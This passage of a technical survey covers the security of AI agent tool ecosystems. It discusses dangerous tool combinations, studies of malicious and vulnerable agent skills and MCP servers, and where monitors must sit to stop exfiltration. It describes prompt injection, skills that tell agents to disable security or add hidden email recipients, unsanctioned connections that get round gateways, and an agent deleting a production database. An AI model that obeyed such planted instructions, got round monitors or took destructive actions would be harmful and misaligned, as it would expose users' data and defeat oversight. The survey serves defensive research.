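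The database server is also a deputy. It holds the database password and receives a properly formed request, but it can't determine whether the request originated with the developer or the bug report. Checking the request more carefully wouldn't help, because either could produce the same one.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies an object and authorises access to it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user who knew only the billing file's name could no longer do anything with it. Similarly, the developer's host could give the model access to only the two duplicate customer records. The stranger's text could still include a request for other customers' records, but the model would have no authority to fetch them. This would limit the leak but not prevent it, because the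 model could still leak the two records it can access.

### Tools that are dangerous together

The formula for total risk counts components separately, but the issue tracker and the database server are dangerous in combination. Noma looked for single tool sets that contain all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", which are access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted input, and the ability to communicate externally. According to Help Net Security, half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally also had the other two.

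This is half of the servers with outside communication, not of all servers. Noma describes its sample only as "hundreds" of popular servers and skills, and the accounts of its work don't explain how it chose them. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) adds that 76% of the MCP servers in organisations had high-risk capabilities and 62% of popular skills had at least one risky trait. The most common was the ability to change state or data. But a capability isn't a defect, and the developer's database server needs this one to remove duplicates.

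In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) found far fewer complete sets of the three capabilities. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from public lists. A language model and human reviewers read the tools' descriptions and flagged 5,666 as potentially risky, and tests in the code editor Cursor confirmed 1,062. Only two of the 96 servers that could send data out (about 2%) had all three capabilities.

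Part of the difference may be that Zhao and colleagues used a stricter test, counting only capabilities they got to work. They also couldn't register for the outside services that about 30% of the servers required. Those services probably include many business systems with private data, which would be common in Noma's sample. So the true share for a company could be well above 2%, but neither study establishes it.

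A user can also assemble the dangerous set of tools from separate servers. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three popular tools, and nine of the chains used tools from more than one server. In each chain, one tool fetched planted text, another could read private data and the last could send it out. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The attack seemed to work better when the tools had related purposes. The one chain that never leaked data combined a web scraper, a work planner and a music catalogue.

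A dangerous combination creates an opportunity for attack, but the model matters at least as much because it strongly affects how often attacks succeed. In tests of one chain without approval prompts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while most attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The tests used only three wordings, so they don't prove that Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would resist an attacker who kept trying.

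The number of possible server pairs grows with each server added. In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, a study for the security company Pynt, Yosef estimated that 9% of set-ups with one server were high-risk, rising to 52% with three servers and 92% with ten. These figures are the share of set-ups that attackers could exploit, not the share they will attack. According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, Yosef called a server high-risk if it both accepted input from unsafe sources and allowed powerful actions, such as running code. He didn't disclose how he calculated the figures for set-ups with more than one server.

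Ten independent risks of 9% give a combined risk of 61%, well below Yosef's 92%. Counting pairs of weaknesses gets closer. Yosef found that 13% of servers accepted unsafe input and 72% exposed a sensitive capability, so ten servers picked at random have about a 75% chance of including both. His finding that risk rises with the number of servers is convincing, but he hasn't explained why it reaches 92%.

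The AI Risk Quadrant report assessed complete agents, covering 100 commercial and publicly available products. According to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), nearly all of them had the conditions that would let a single hostile document take them over. Like the other surveys, the report measured whether these conditions existed, and an agent can have them without ever being compromised.

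Looking only for these combinations can also miss serious risks. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" advises against giving one agent all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and the power to change things or communicate externally. A Security Boulevard article argues that the rule has already failed, citing the Amazon Q coding extension, where an attacker inserted an instruction to wipe files and cloud resources. This is a weak counterexample because the agent had untrusted input, the power to change things, and arguably access to sensitive systems, so it may have had all three. In the article's stronger example, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database with no attacker involved. The developer's database server could likewise empty the customer table by mistake, even if she removed the issue tracker and every other component.

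### Isolation and shared flaws

The formula assumes that any compromise loses everything. Suppose instead that isolation confines each of the twenty components to a twentieth of what the developer wants to protect. The chance that at least one component fails is still 18.2%, but the expected loss falls from 18.2% of the total value to 1%. In a real agent, the value can't be divided so evenly. The customer table may be worth more than everything else on the laptop, and the database server needs access to it to work.

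Components also probably don't fail independently, because they often depend on the same code. The plugin-pin flaw that the security company AIR found in four coding agents affected every pinned plugin in those agents, however carefully each author worked. A flaw in a widely used MCP library could similarly affect servers from unrelated publishers.

If each component's risk stays the same, such links between components don't necessarily raise the chance that at least one fails. If all twenty components have a 1% annual risk from exactly the same flaw, they fail together, and the agent's total risk is 1%. If no two can fail in the same year, the total risk is 20%. The 18.2% risk for components that fail independently is close to that worst case.

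Shared flaws cause harm in other ways. They can defeat isolation, because putting components in separate sandboxes makes them no safer if every sandbox has the same hole. They can also add a risk that no component author controls. If a flaw in the host has a 5% chance of exposing the agent, on top of the twenty independent risks of 1%, the total risk rises to 22.3%. Uninstalling all but one component would still leave a risk of about 6%. The same flaw could also affect all of a company's laptops in the same week.

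### Two layers that miss the same attack

It is optimistic to assume that protective layers fail independently. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If the second layer misses half of the attacks that the first missed, 5% get through, and if both layers miss exactly the same attacks, 10% do. Calculating their combined protection therefore requires knowing how often the second layer fails when the first has already failed, which can't be worked out from each layer's separate miss rate.

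If an agent and its reviewer are both language models, they may well fail in the same cases, since an ambiguous request can mislead both. Text planted in a tool result could also deceive both the agent and Codex's reviewer, though it can't reach Claude Code's classifier directly. A sandbox doesn't interpret text, so it should be less likely to fail in the same cases as a reviewer.

A weak second layer adds little even when its failures are independent. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and about 86% of the testers failed to refuse theirs. If one of these testers checked everything the classifier let through, and their failures were independent of the classifier's, the misses would fall only from 11% to about 9.5%.

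Layers differ from components because any one layer that checks a call can stop it. The best-shot rule therefore applies, and each party is tempted to leave the checking to another. Cheng (2005) argues in *Redundancy and Reliability* that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable for this reason. For example, the QGIS server relies on the host to ask for approval, but it may run on a host that never does.

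Layers can also fail because of what passes between them. Suppose the developer approves deleting the customer record called "duplicate", but an adapter translates that name into the wrong row number. The database then deletes the wrong customer's record, even though the approval was genuine and the command was valid. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, built a system that makes each step prove that it preserved what the previous one approved. In their tests it stopped all 2,560 attacks, while the best of the incomplete combinations they compared let 65.6% cause harm. They run a security company and designed both the system and the faults, and they caution that the results don't estimate the probability of real attacks. The tests show that checks which work separately can fail when one of them drops information that another needs.

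## How often do unsafe or hostile components reach users?

Hostile components seem to be rare in public listings. The largest study that confirmed its cases found them in 0.16% of skills. A smaller one found them in 1.9%, mostly on a marketplace that was under attack at the time. Security weaknesses are much more common, affecting roughly a quarter of skills and 7% to 8% of MCP servers. None of these studies measured how many people had installed the hostile components.

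Reports often use "unsafe" to describe risky capabilities, vulnerabilities and malicious components. The developer's database skill has a risky capability, which it needs to do its job, because it can lead the agent to change customer records. It would have a vulnerability if its script ran text from a customer's record as a command, since a stranger could then control it. It would be malicious only if its author meant it to do harm, for example by copying the developer's login keys.

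Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for vulnerabilities in skills in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. A second study with the same first author, *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), was a search for malicious ones. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues looked for both in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, mainly on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills. They work for Snyk, a security company that offers a skill scanner. In *Context Matters*, a paper for an ACM workshop, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) took skills that scanners had flagged and checked whether the surrounding project explained the flags. For MCP servers, Kraishan (2026) scanned two-thirds of the official registry in the preprint *Same Name, Different Server*, which also cites an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues.

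| Study | Sample | What it counted | How it confirmed a case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills, December 2025 | Any vulnerability, deliberate or not | Automated scan, tested against 200 hand-labelled skills | 26.1% of the 31,132 |
| *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* | 98,380 skills, January 2026 | Deliberate abuse | Ran suspicious skills in isolation; two researchers reviewed the results | 157, or 0.16% of the 98,380 |
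| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, February 2026 | At least one critical issue | Automated scan | 534, or 13.4% of the 3,984 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 | Malicious skills | Manual review of flagged skills | 76, or 1.9% of the 3,984 |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 pairings of a skill and its project, all flagged by two scanners | Pairings where the project itself looked suspicious | A language model read the project; people checked 18 projects | 15, or 0.52% of the 2,887 |
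| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers, August 2026 | High-severity vulnerabilities | Automated scan, corrected using 294 hand-labelled findings | About 7.6% of the 14,353 |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source MCP servers | General vulnerabilities | Automated code analysis | 7.2% of the 1,899 |

### Why one study found 26.1% and the other 0.16%

Both skill studies used the same two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, a month apart, so most of the gap between their results comes from what they counted and how much proof they required.

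*Agent Skills in the Wild* uses "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code, and patterns that could do harm even if nobody intended it, because its scanner can't reliably tell these apart. For example, a skill counts as vulnerable if it doesn't specify which versions of third-party software it needs. Two automated tools picked out 12,847 of the 31,132 skills. A language model then read each of these in full, and 8,126 remained. The model needed more confidence to overturn a finding than to confirm one, so the process favoured false alarms over misses. In the hand-labelled sample, 86.7% of the skills the scanner flagged were vulnerable in this broad sense, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable ones. The paper estimates that the true share of vulnerable skills is between 23% and 30%.

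*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* counted a skill as malicious only if there was evidence of intent. A first scan narrowed the 98,380 skills to 4,287. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and watched for signs such as a key leaving the machine. Two researchers reviewed the 762 skills that showed such signs and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security-testing programs. The registries removed 147 of the 157 within 30 days of being notified, which supports the classification.

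A skill that is unsafe through carelessness rather than malice therefore counts toward the first figure but not the second. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because *Agent Skills in the Wild* also found patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent" in 5.2% of its 31,132 skills, more than 30 times the confirmed rate. Many of these skills were probably harmless, like the ones the later reviewers ruled out.

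But the later study also missed some hostile skills, partly because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. Researchers rechecked 413 of its 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were missed attacks and 93.2% contained dormant triggers that the test hadn't set off. If the same rate of missed attacks held for all 4,130, the malicious share would rise from 0.16% to about 0.24% of the 98,380 skills. If every candidate with a dormant trigger were hostile too, the share would be about 4.2%. The paper doesn't establish how many were, so 0.16% is best read as a minimum.

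One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills, each imitating a different brand. Without those 85, the confirmed rate would fall to 0.07%.

### ClawHub's higher figures

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues probably found a higher share of malicious components partly because they examined ClawHub during a wave of attacks. They also confirmed cases by manual review, which can catch code that stays dormant in a short test.

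Besides the critical issues, Snyk found that 1,467 skills (36.8% of the 3,984) had an issue of another severity level, such as unsafe handling of passwords. An earlier Snyk headline, which Holzbauer and colleagues cite, called these "1467 Malicious Payloads", about 19 times the number of malicious skills Snyk had confirmed. Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier*, a vendor's blog post, repeats the headline's claim.

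The marketplaces' own labels have a similar problem. Holzbauer and colleagues report that ClawHub's scans marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, compared with 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. When five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills, at least one flagged 8,402 of them (31%), but all five flagged only 33. Many of the flagged skills may be legitimate. A skill that reads cloud passwords looks dangerous by itself but reasonable in a project that manages cloud servers. This is why so few pairings remained suspicious once the model had read the project.

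The 0.52% is a share of skills that had already failed two scans, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.16%. It also excludes skills from ClawHub, which have no surrounding GitHub project to read. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could build a convincing project around a hostile skill.

### Weaknesses in MCP servers

The most common serious weakness Kraishan found is that a server accepts network connections without checking who is connecting. The scanner reported this in 9.57% of the 14,353 servers. Anyone who can reach such a server may be able to use its tools, even if the server's author is honest.

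Before correction, 11.1% of the servers had a high-severity finding. Of the hand-labelled findings, which covered all severities, only 56% were real. For command injection, where a stranger's text ends up running as a command, only 17% were real, so a scanner's alarm about it is weak evidence. The flaw itself still matters a great deal and is prominent among confirmed cases. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) validated 24 MCP vulnerabilities from 119 records in CVE, the public register of known software flaws. Most involved command injection, path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) or remote code execution.

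Kraishan also examined 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two contained a real problem. The repositories averaged 19 files each, so the share of servers with a missed problem could be much higher than the share of files. The corrected 7.6% is close to Hasan and colleagues' 7.2%, but this may be a coincidence because the two studies used different methods and samples.

The evidence on hostile MCP servers is weaker. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Hasan and colleagues also found "tool poisoning", which usually means hidden instructions to the model in a tool's description, in 5.5% of their 1,899 servers. Li and Gao's *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries and found 833 with exploitable flaws but only 18 with suspicious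 or vulnerable descriptions. Dividing by 67,057 would understate both rates, because this analysis covered servers from only four of the registries. Even so, 5.5% of 1,899 is about 104 servers, far more than 18, so the two studies probably used very different definitions. Neither establishes how many server authors meant harm, so there is no figure for MCP servers comparable to the 0.16% for skills.

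*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested running servers instead of reading code. It audited 414 of 640 servers that it could reach over the internet, and its findings led to 68 registered security advisories. One server can have several vulnerabilities, so the number of advisories may not equal the number of vulnerable servers.

Noma found that about one in four MCP servers exposes agents to code execution, according to Help Net Security. That figure measures what the servers can do, not how many are defective or malicious.

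### Instructions and code in flagged components

OX Security, another vendor, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They included MCP servers, skills, and packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python software. Infosecurity Magazine reports these results:

| Feature | Share of flagged MCP servers | Share of flagged skills |
|---|---|---|
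| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |
| Instructions to send data out | Not reported | 44% |

The percentages are shares of the components that OX flagged, and the article doesn't give the number flagged. They therefore describe how suspicious components work but don't measure how common such components are among the 542,207.

The 0% is also less surprising because a skill is usually a folder of text and scripts with no installation program, which leaves little for that test to find. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found malicious code patterns in all 76 of their confirmed skills and prompt injection in 91% of them. By contrast, *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* found 84.2% of its 632 harmful features in the skills' main instruction files and 8.5% in program code. The results may differ partly because the studies classify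 features differently, since a sentence that tells the agent to download and run a program could count as an instruction or as code.

OX also reported that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, where nobody else can verify which code is running. It could find a source owner for 70%, compared with 93% of npm packages. The article is unclear about whether the 67% and 70% refer to all the MCP servers or only the flagged ones. OX also reported that 82%, presumably of the servers it considered malicious, were malicious in the first version it saw, so pinning them to that version would have kept the malicious code in place.

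### Skills that stole from their users

In February 2026, the OpenSourceMalware team documented more than 30 malicious skills aimed at users of Claude Code and OpenClaw. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the first documented real-world campaign of its kind. When they published, at least eight of the malicious skills they had confirmed themselves were still available on ClawHub. Holzbauer and colleagues report that malicious skills tried to steal private information from Macs and redirect cryptocurrency.

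The size of the campaign is uncertain. Obot reports that the security team Antiy CERT counted 1,184 poisoned skills on ClawHub and named the campaign ClawHavoc. Snyk confirmed only 76 among the 3,984 skills it analysed, whereas Antiy's count would be 30% of that total. Antiy may have counted copies that Snyk merged, or counted later, when ClawHub was larger (it had grown to 18,412 skills by 9 March).

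Marketplaces introduced automatic scanning after reports of malicious skills, so it probably wasn't available to the first victims. Claude Code and OpenClaw both offer a sandbox, but accounts of the campaign don't show whether the victims had turned it on. If a hostile program ran in an unsandboxed shell, the bypass was an exemption, because an available setting would have confined the program. This was probably the usual case, since Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Some of the skills also included instructions for the agent to disable security measures, which would create a new exemption. If a user followed a skill's instructions and installed the program outside the agent, the bypass was a coverage gap.

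Straiker, also a security vendor, describes ClawHub skills that drained wallets on the cryptocurrency network Solana. The skills spread as agents promoted them to each other on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The skills stored keys as plain text and sent payments through services that the attackers controlled. Straiker doesn't specify in its summary which shared layers were running. The payments may not have bypassed any of them, because a permission rule that allows an agent to pay, and a sandbox that lets it reach the payment service, would also allow a payment to a thief. But a sandbox could have blocked access to the file that held the keys, so leaving that file readable would be an exemption.

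*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* gives better evidence of the type of bypass but doesn't identify any victims. Three of its confirmed malicious skills used the host's option to skip permission checks, which is an exemption. Another used hooks to send the results of tool calls to outside servers, which is a coverage gap if the host's sandbox doesn't cover hooks. An email skill told the agent to add a hidden recipient to messages, which requires no bypass if the user already lets the agent send email.

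Researchers often cite two other cases that weren't attacks on users who had installed a hostile component. According to *Agent Skills in the Wild*, one was a demonstration by the security company Cato Networks of a skill that installed ransomware, and the other was the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which the attackers used Claude Code with hostile MCP servers as their own tool.

### How scanning distorts the estimates

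A hostile author can get a component past marketplace checks: OX's malicious test server was accepted by 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces, according to Commit's *MCP's Security Crisis Is Architectural, Not Accidental*, a vendor's blog post. Any study that starts with a scan may have similar blind spots. If researchers know the scanner's error rates, they can correct for them:

true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

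Precision is the share of flagged components that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe components that the scanner flags. To correct the flagged share for scanner errors, we can multiply it by precision and divide by recall. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, this gives 26.1% × 0.867 ÷ 0.825, or 27.4%. The correction is small because the false alarms and the misses nearly cancel out.

Nobody knows what share of hostile components scanners catch, because researchers can test a scanner only on attacks they already recognise. If a scan catches half of the hostile skills, the true rate is twice the confirmed one. A rising count could mean that there are more attacks or that the scanner has improved.

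False alarms, by contrast, inflate the count, especially when hostile components are rare. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are hostile. A scanner that caught all 160 and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise 1,158 alarms, of which only 14% would be correct. Reporting the alarm rate as the share of hostile skills would overstate that share about sevenfold.

Removals can also hide hostile components. *Agent Skills in the Wild* excluded 7,353 of the 42,447 skills it originally collected (17.3%) because their repositories had disappeared. If only 1% of the excluded skills had been hostile, those hostile skills would make up 0.17% of the full collection, about the same as the confirmed rate in the later study.

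A component can also change after a scan. In Snyk's data, 2.9% of ClawHub skills and 21% of the confirmed malicious skills relied on outside content that their publishers could change at any time. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories, which an attacker could have taken over.

Kraishan found that 370 (4.2%) of the 8,900 MCP servers with more than one published version had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. Some had probably only changed hosting companies, but a scan of the old service provides little information about the new one. The official registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a change in what a tool does may not show up there.

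*Scan Before You Install* (2026) points out that scanners also tend to check each skill separately, so they can miss dangerous combinations. It adds that the test sets for scanners consist mainly of deliberate malware, so the scanners' performance on honest mistakes is largely unmeasured.

### From listings to installations

A user's risk per skill would equal the share of hostile listings only if people chose skills at random. With 0.16% of skills hostile, someone who picked twenty at random would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one hostile skill. The earlier example gave 18.2% because it assumed a 1% risk for each component.

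Popular skills may be safer. Snyk's scanners found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw malicious skills with significant download counts, and they warn that publishers can inflate those counts. Among MCP servers, Kraishan found that popularity on GitHub was only weakly associated with fewer serious findings. People who search for a familiar name may face a higher risk than people who choose at random, since the publisher of the 85 brand imitations was presumably trying to attract those searchers.

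## Where must a check sit so that no component can go round it?

A component can't bypass a check placed where every path to the harm must pass, but that place depends on the harm. Data leaving the developer's laptop must cross the operating system boundary, and a change to the customer records must go through the database. A gateway that checks tool calls sits earlier than both, and a component that acts on its own can bypass it.

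Suppose the developer asks the agent to remove the duplicate customer, and the model calls the deletion tool. Her local database server deletes the row. The server then reads the whole customer table and sends a copy to its publisher over a network connection that doesn't appear in any tool call.

| Position of the check | What it sees | What it can stop | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call gateway | The request to delete one row, and the reply | The deletion, but not the connection | That the server does only what the call describes |
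| Operating system boundary | The server's process opening a connection, and often the data it sends | The connection, before any data leaves | The operating system or virtual machine, and the judge that approves connections |
| Receiving service (the customer database) | The statements that delete the row and read the table | Either statement, if the database checks both | Its own code, and whoever issues permissions |

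The connection also has a receiving service of its own, the publisher's machine. A check there is useless because the publisher wants the data.

### At the tool-call gateway

The monitor that Chinaei describes, called ARM, is a proxy between the agent's MCP client and its tool servers. Each call goes through four layers in order, and any of them can deny it:

1. Fixed limits. ARM denies a call if a text argument is longer than 10,000 characters, names a sensitive file or looks like a password or key. It also sets a limit of 100 calls per tool in a session, and denies a call if the tool's input format has changed since its first use.
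2. Origins. ARM records which results fed into which later calls, and denies a call that depends on data from an untrusted source.
3. Limits derived from the input format. For example, a free-text field such as "comment" may hold at most 100 characters.
4. The operator's own rules on which tools the session may use, and how.

No language model takes part in these decisions, so people can analyse and test each layer separately. All the enforcement code comes to about 910 lines of Python, short enough to read in full. Comparing input formats also partly fixes the problem with "always allow". It catches a tool that has gained a new argument since the developer approved it, but not one whose code has changed while its input format stayed the same.

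The second layer is deliberately overcautious. After a denial, ARM treats the next call as possibly influenced by it and denies that call too, even if it is harmless. Chinaei's three test scenarios are all attacks, so they don't show how much ordinary work this would block.

Chinaei claims complete mediation for ARM because it is the only proxy between the client and the tool servers, with "no alternative path". This assumes ARM is installed that way. Even then, it covers at most the model's MCP calls, because the shell, the hook and the database server's own connection don't pass through the proxy.

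A gateway can also check whether a call's arguments match what the user wanted. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2027) describes one version, IntentFlow. It lists what the user's request authorises, such as a recipient, a file or a database address. It then checks each argument that determines whom or what the call reaches against this list, and traces where the argument's value came from.

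Checking only a value's source isn't enough, because a value can come from a trusted place and still be wrong. If the developer asks the agent to send a report to her manager, the model might pick the legal team's address from the company directory, and a source check would accept it. Ameur and colleagues built 50 attacks using what they call trusted but unauthorised values. A source check let all 50 through, while IntentFlow stopped all 50 and allowed all 50 harmless tasks in the same set. A stricter check, which accepted only values that appeared word for word in the request, also stopped every attack, but it refused 16 of the harmless tasks because the user had referred to a person or an address by another name.

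In a second test, a live model chose the tool calls during 110 attacks. It proposed a corrupted call in 17 of them, and IntentFlow blocked all 17. The other 93 attacks failed because the model did not propose a corrupted call. Since IntentFlow was tested on only 17 corrupted calls, its true blocking rate could plausibly be as low as 82%. It also allowed 48 of 50 harmless tasks. The model was a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, and a current model might propose corrupted calls in more or fewer of the attacks.

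In both tests, Ameur and colleagues gave IntentFlow a correct list of what the user had authorised. In the second, they also identified the malicious documents for it. A real gateway would have to infer both. It would also have to identify which arguments need the strict comparison, and IntentFlow missed 25.9% of these arguments when it did this for six third-party connectors.

On a larger set of 200 attacks, 24 succeeded. All 24 changed the text of a message, event or file rather than its destination, a kind of change IntentFlow doesn't claim to prevent. IntentFlow can also block harmless requests. In a test where it often couldn't match a service's name to an address, it allowed only 14 of 30 harmless requests, or 28 if a user who always answered correctly confirmed the doubtful ones. Its checks on database queries flag statements that change data, so the tested version would probably also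 refuse the developer's deletion.

Just before a call runs, IntentFlow compares its fingerprint with that of the approved call, so the database server receives exactly the approved request. This check can't cover what the server does next, because it has no arguments to compare.

### At the operating system boundary

An ordinary program, whether a tool server, a hook or a skill's script, must make a system call to the operating system to open a file or a network connection. A check on system calls therefore covers a tool server's undeclared connection, provided the server runs inside the environment that the check supervises.

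*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes such a check for coding agents on Linux. The kernel, the core of the operating system, pauses each relevant system call until AgentBouncer allows or denies the request. A fixed list of 60 rules allows common, harmless requests. A language model judges whether each remaining request is necessary for the task and safe. If the model denies a request, only that request fails, and the tool can continue its other work.

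An average task needed 28,167 decisions. The model made about eight of them, and the fixed list and saved answers handled the rest. Joos and Pradel estimate that without the list and saved answers, the model's decisions for one task would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13.

A system call reveals the address of a connection but usually not its content, which is encrypted. AgentBouncer therefore blocks all direct connections out of the environment and leaves a proxy as the only exit. The proxy decrypts web traffic so the model can check what a program is sending and where. In one test attack, which closely resembles the database server's, hidden code tried to read a configuration file and post it to an outside address. The model allowed the reading in three of the four versions, since reading the file did no harm by itself, but it denied every attempt to post the file.

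For connections that aren't web traffic, including most database connections, the model receives only the destination. AgentBouncer could therefore approve or deny the server's connection to the customer database, but it couldn't distinguish deleting one row from deleting all of them.

The most relevant of Joos and Pradel's tests used tools that did their advertised job while secretly doing something harmful. Of 85 such attacks, six succeeded. About half succeeded against AgentSentinel, an earlier system that monitors programs and stops them after they misbehave. In 24 of the study's 340 attacks, AgentSentinel stopped the program only after the full damage was done, so even a check that can't be avoided can act too late.

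The tools in this test misbehaved while the agent was calling them. The tests don't cover a database server that opens its connection between calls, when the server is still running but the model has no current tool call to compare the connection with.

Most of the 36 successful attacks took steps that didn't look dangerous, such as reading a possibly sensitive file and doing nothing with it. Two succeeded because the model had earlier approved a whole folder and AgentBouncer reused that approval. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks applies here too. The system would hardly be usable without the model's judgement, though. When Joos and Pradel denied everything outside the fixed list, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8% of its tasks.

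AgentBouncer has to decide on each request at once, which is difficult when a harmless step and the first step of an attack look the same. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can postpone this decision. The agent and everything it starts run inside a small virtual machine, and all file and network traffic leaving that machine passes through the monitor. If a change to a file is ambiguous, the monitor applies it to a copy that only the agent can see. If an outgoing request is ambiguous, the monitor can hold it and give the agent a stand-in reply. The agent carries on, and a person or, as in the tests, a language model judges the action later, before anything becomes irreversible.

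Suppose an online set-up guide instructs the agent to install a Git hook. Many legitimate guides do this, so the monitor lets the agent install the hook in the copy. If the hook then tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the request and the judge discards the hook. If the monitor had to decide when the agent first wrote the hook, it would have no evidence against the hook.

Most decisions follow a written policy. It releases an outgoing effect if the values that control it, such as the destination, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go there. The judge decides on anything addressed to a party the policy doesn't name, so the database server's connection would wait for a decision, assuming the server runs inside the virtual machine and nobody has listed its publisher as trusted. Some requests can't wait because the agent needs the real reply to continue, and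 the judge has to decide on those before the monitor sends them.

Hempel and colleagues argue from the design that nothing leaves the virtual machine unless the monitor releases it, even if the agent is entirely hostile. The monitor releases traffic to the model's provider without judging it, and only tests can show whether it releases the right things otherwise. Those tests assume that nobody deliberately disguises the data, but a hostile database server might. Disguised data bound for a trusted destination might then get through, although a request to an unfamiliar destination would still go to the judge.

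The table gives the main results for both systems, with the unprotected agent's figure first in each pair.

| | AgentBouncer | Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 340 attacks on a software environment | 629 cases of planted instructions |
| Attacks that succeeded | 99.41%, then 10.59% | 47.0%, then 2.7% |
| Tasks completed when there was no attack | 71.47%, then 72.94% | 82.7%, then 85.1% |
| Added cost | 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task | 17.7% more tokens (units of text the models process), plus about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per web request |
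| What the attacks ran on | Real programs in containers | Simulated tools |

The attacks differ, so the 2.7% doesn't show that Kairos is safer. The small gains in completed tasks are probably due to chance. The 47 seconds that AgentBouncer adds are substantial, since the average task took a minute without it, but the delay matters less when nobody is waiting for the result.

The last row gives the most important limitation of the Kairos results. The benchmark's tools are simulated, so they produce no real files or traffic for a virtual machine to intercept. Hempel and colleagues therefore fed each simulated call to the monitor through an adapter. The success rates test the policy and the judge but not the boundary. The researchers measured the timings, in milliseconds, on the real mechanism.

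Kairos also did worse on open-ended tasks. Only 1.7% of attacks succeeded there, compared with 37.8% against an unprotected agent, but during attacks the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks instead of 55.5%, because later steps often depended on something the monitor was holding. When the attacker kept rewriting its instructions, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. As with AgentBouncer, strict denial was impractical. When the monitor refused everything the policy couldn't approve, the agent completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks instead of 85.1%, and security didn't measurably improve.

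### At the service that receives the effect

If the server deletes every row in the table instead of one, only a check in the database can catch it, because only the database receives the server's statement.

CONTINUITY, the system that Zheng and Yang built to carry an approval intact from step to step, puts its final check at the service that receives the request. After verifying every earlier step, a verifier issues a permit for one exact action. The permit names the user and the agent, expires after a short time and works only once. Just before acting, the receiving service compares the permit with the requested action, and checks that the policy hasn't changed and nobody has revoked the approval. If the server held a permit to delete one row, the database would reject a statement that deleted them all. If the database also required permits for reading, the server couldn't copy the whole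 table without a permit to do so.

Ordinary databases don't recognise such permits. A company could put a broker that checks permits in front of the database, but the server could go round it if it still had a password for the database itself. Zheng and Yang therefore define the requirement by an action's effect rather than the tool used. Email, a web request, a browser, a shell command and another agent can all send out the same data, so each needs a service that requires a permit.

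In the control test, an action reached its target by an alternative path that lacked this check and didn't require a permit. The harm occurred although every signature and permit on the normal path was correct. The test suite contains 128 combinations of a fault and a field of work, such as payments or email. The full system prevented harm in all 128, but 24 caused harm when mediation was incomplete, meaning that a path lacked the check. Two other single omissions were equally damaging, and none was worse.

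The full system completed all 700 harmless tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for a further decision. Producing and checking the proofs and permit took about 7 milliseconds. However, the receiving services were simulated in memory, and the test used no language model. Real services can fail halfway through an action or repeat it, and the simulation did not include either problem.

The permit also can't correct a bad approval. If a trusted directory gives the wrong account number for a supplier, CONTINUITY will pass that number to the bank unchanged.

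### The claim that Governed MCP withdrew

Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, describes a gateway for tool calls that runs inside the kernel of an experimental operating system called Anima OS. Son put it there because most safety libraries run in the same process as the agent, where the agent's code can skip them. Agents in Anima OS run in a sandbox and can't reach the kernel's memory, so they can't change the gateway.

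The first version of the paper claimed that the gateway covered all 123 paths from agents to the system ("100% mediated"). Son withdrew the claim in the July 2026 revision, after a rebuilt test listed 59 paths, of which the gateway checked 43.

| Kind of path | Total | Checked | Only reads information | Reaches nothing protected | Unchecked and reaches something protected |
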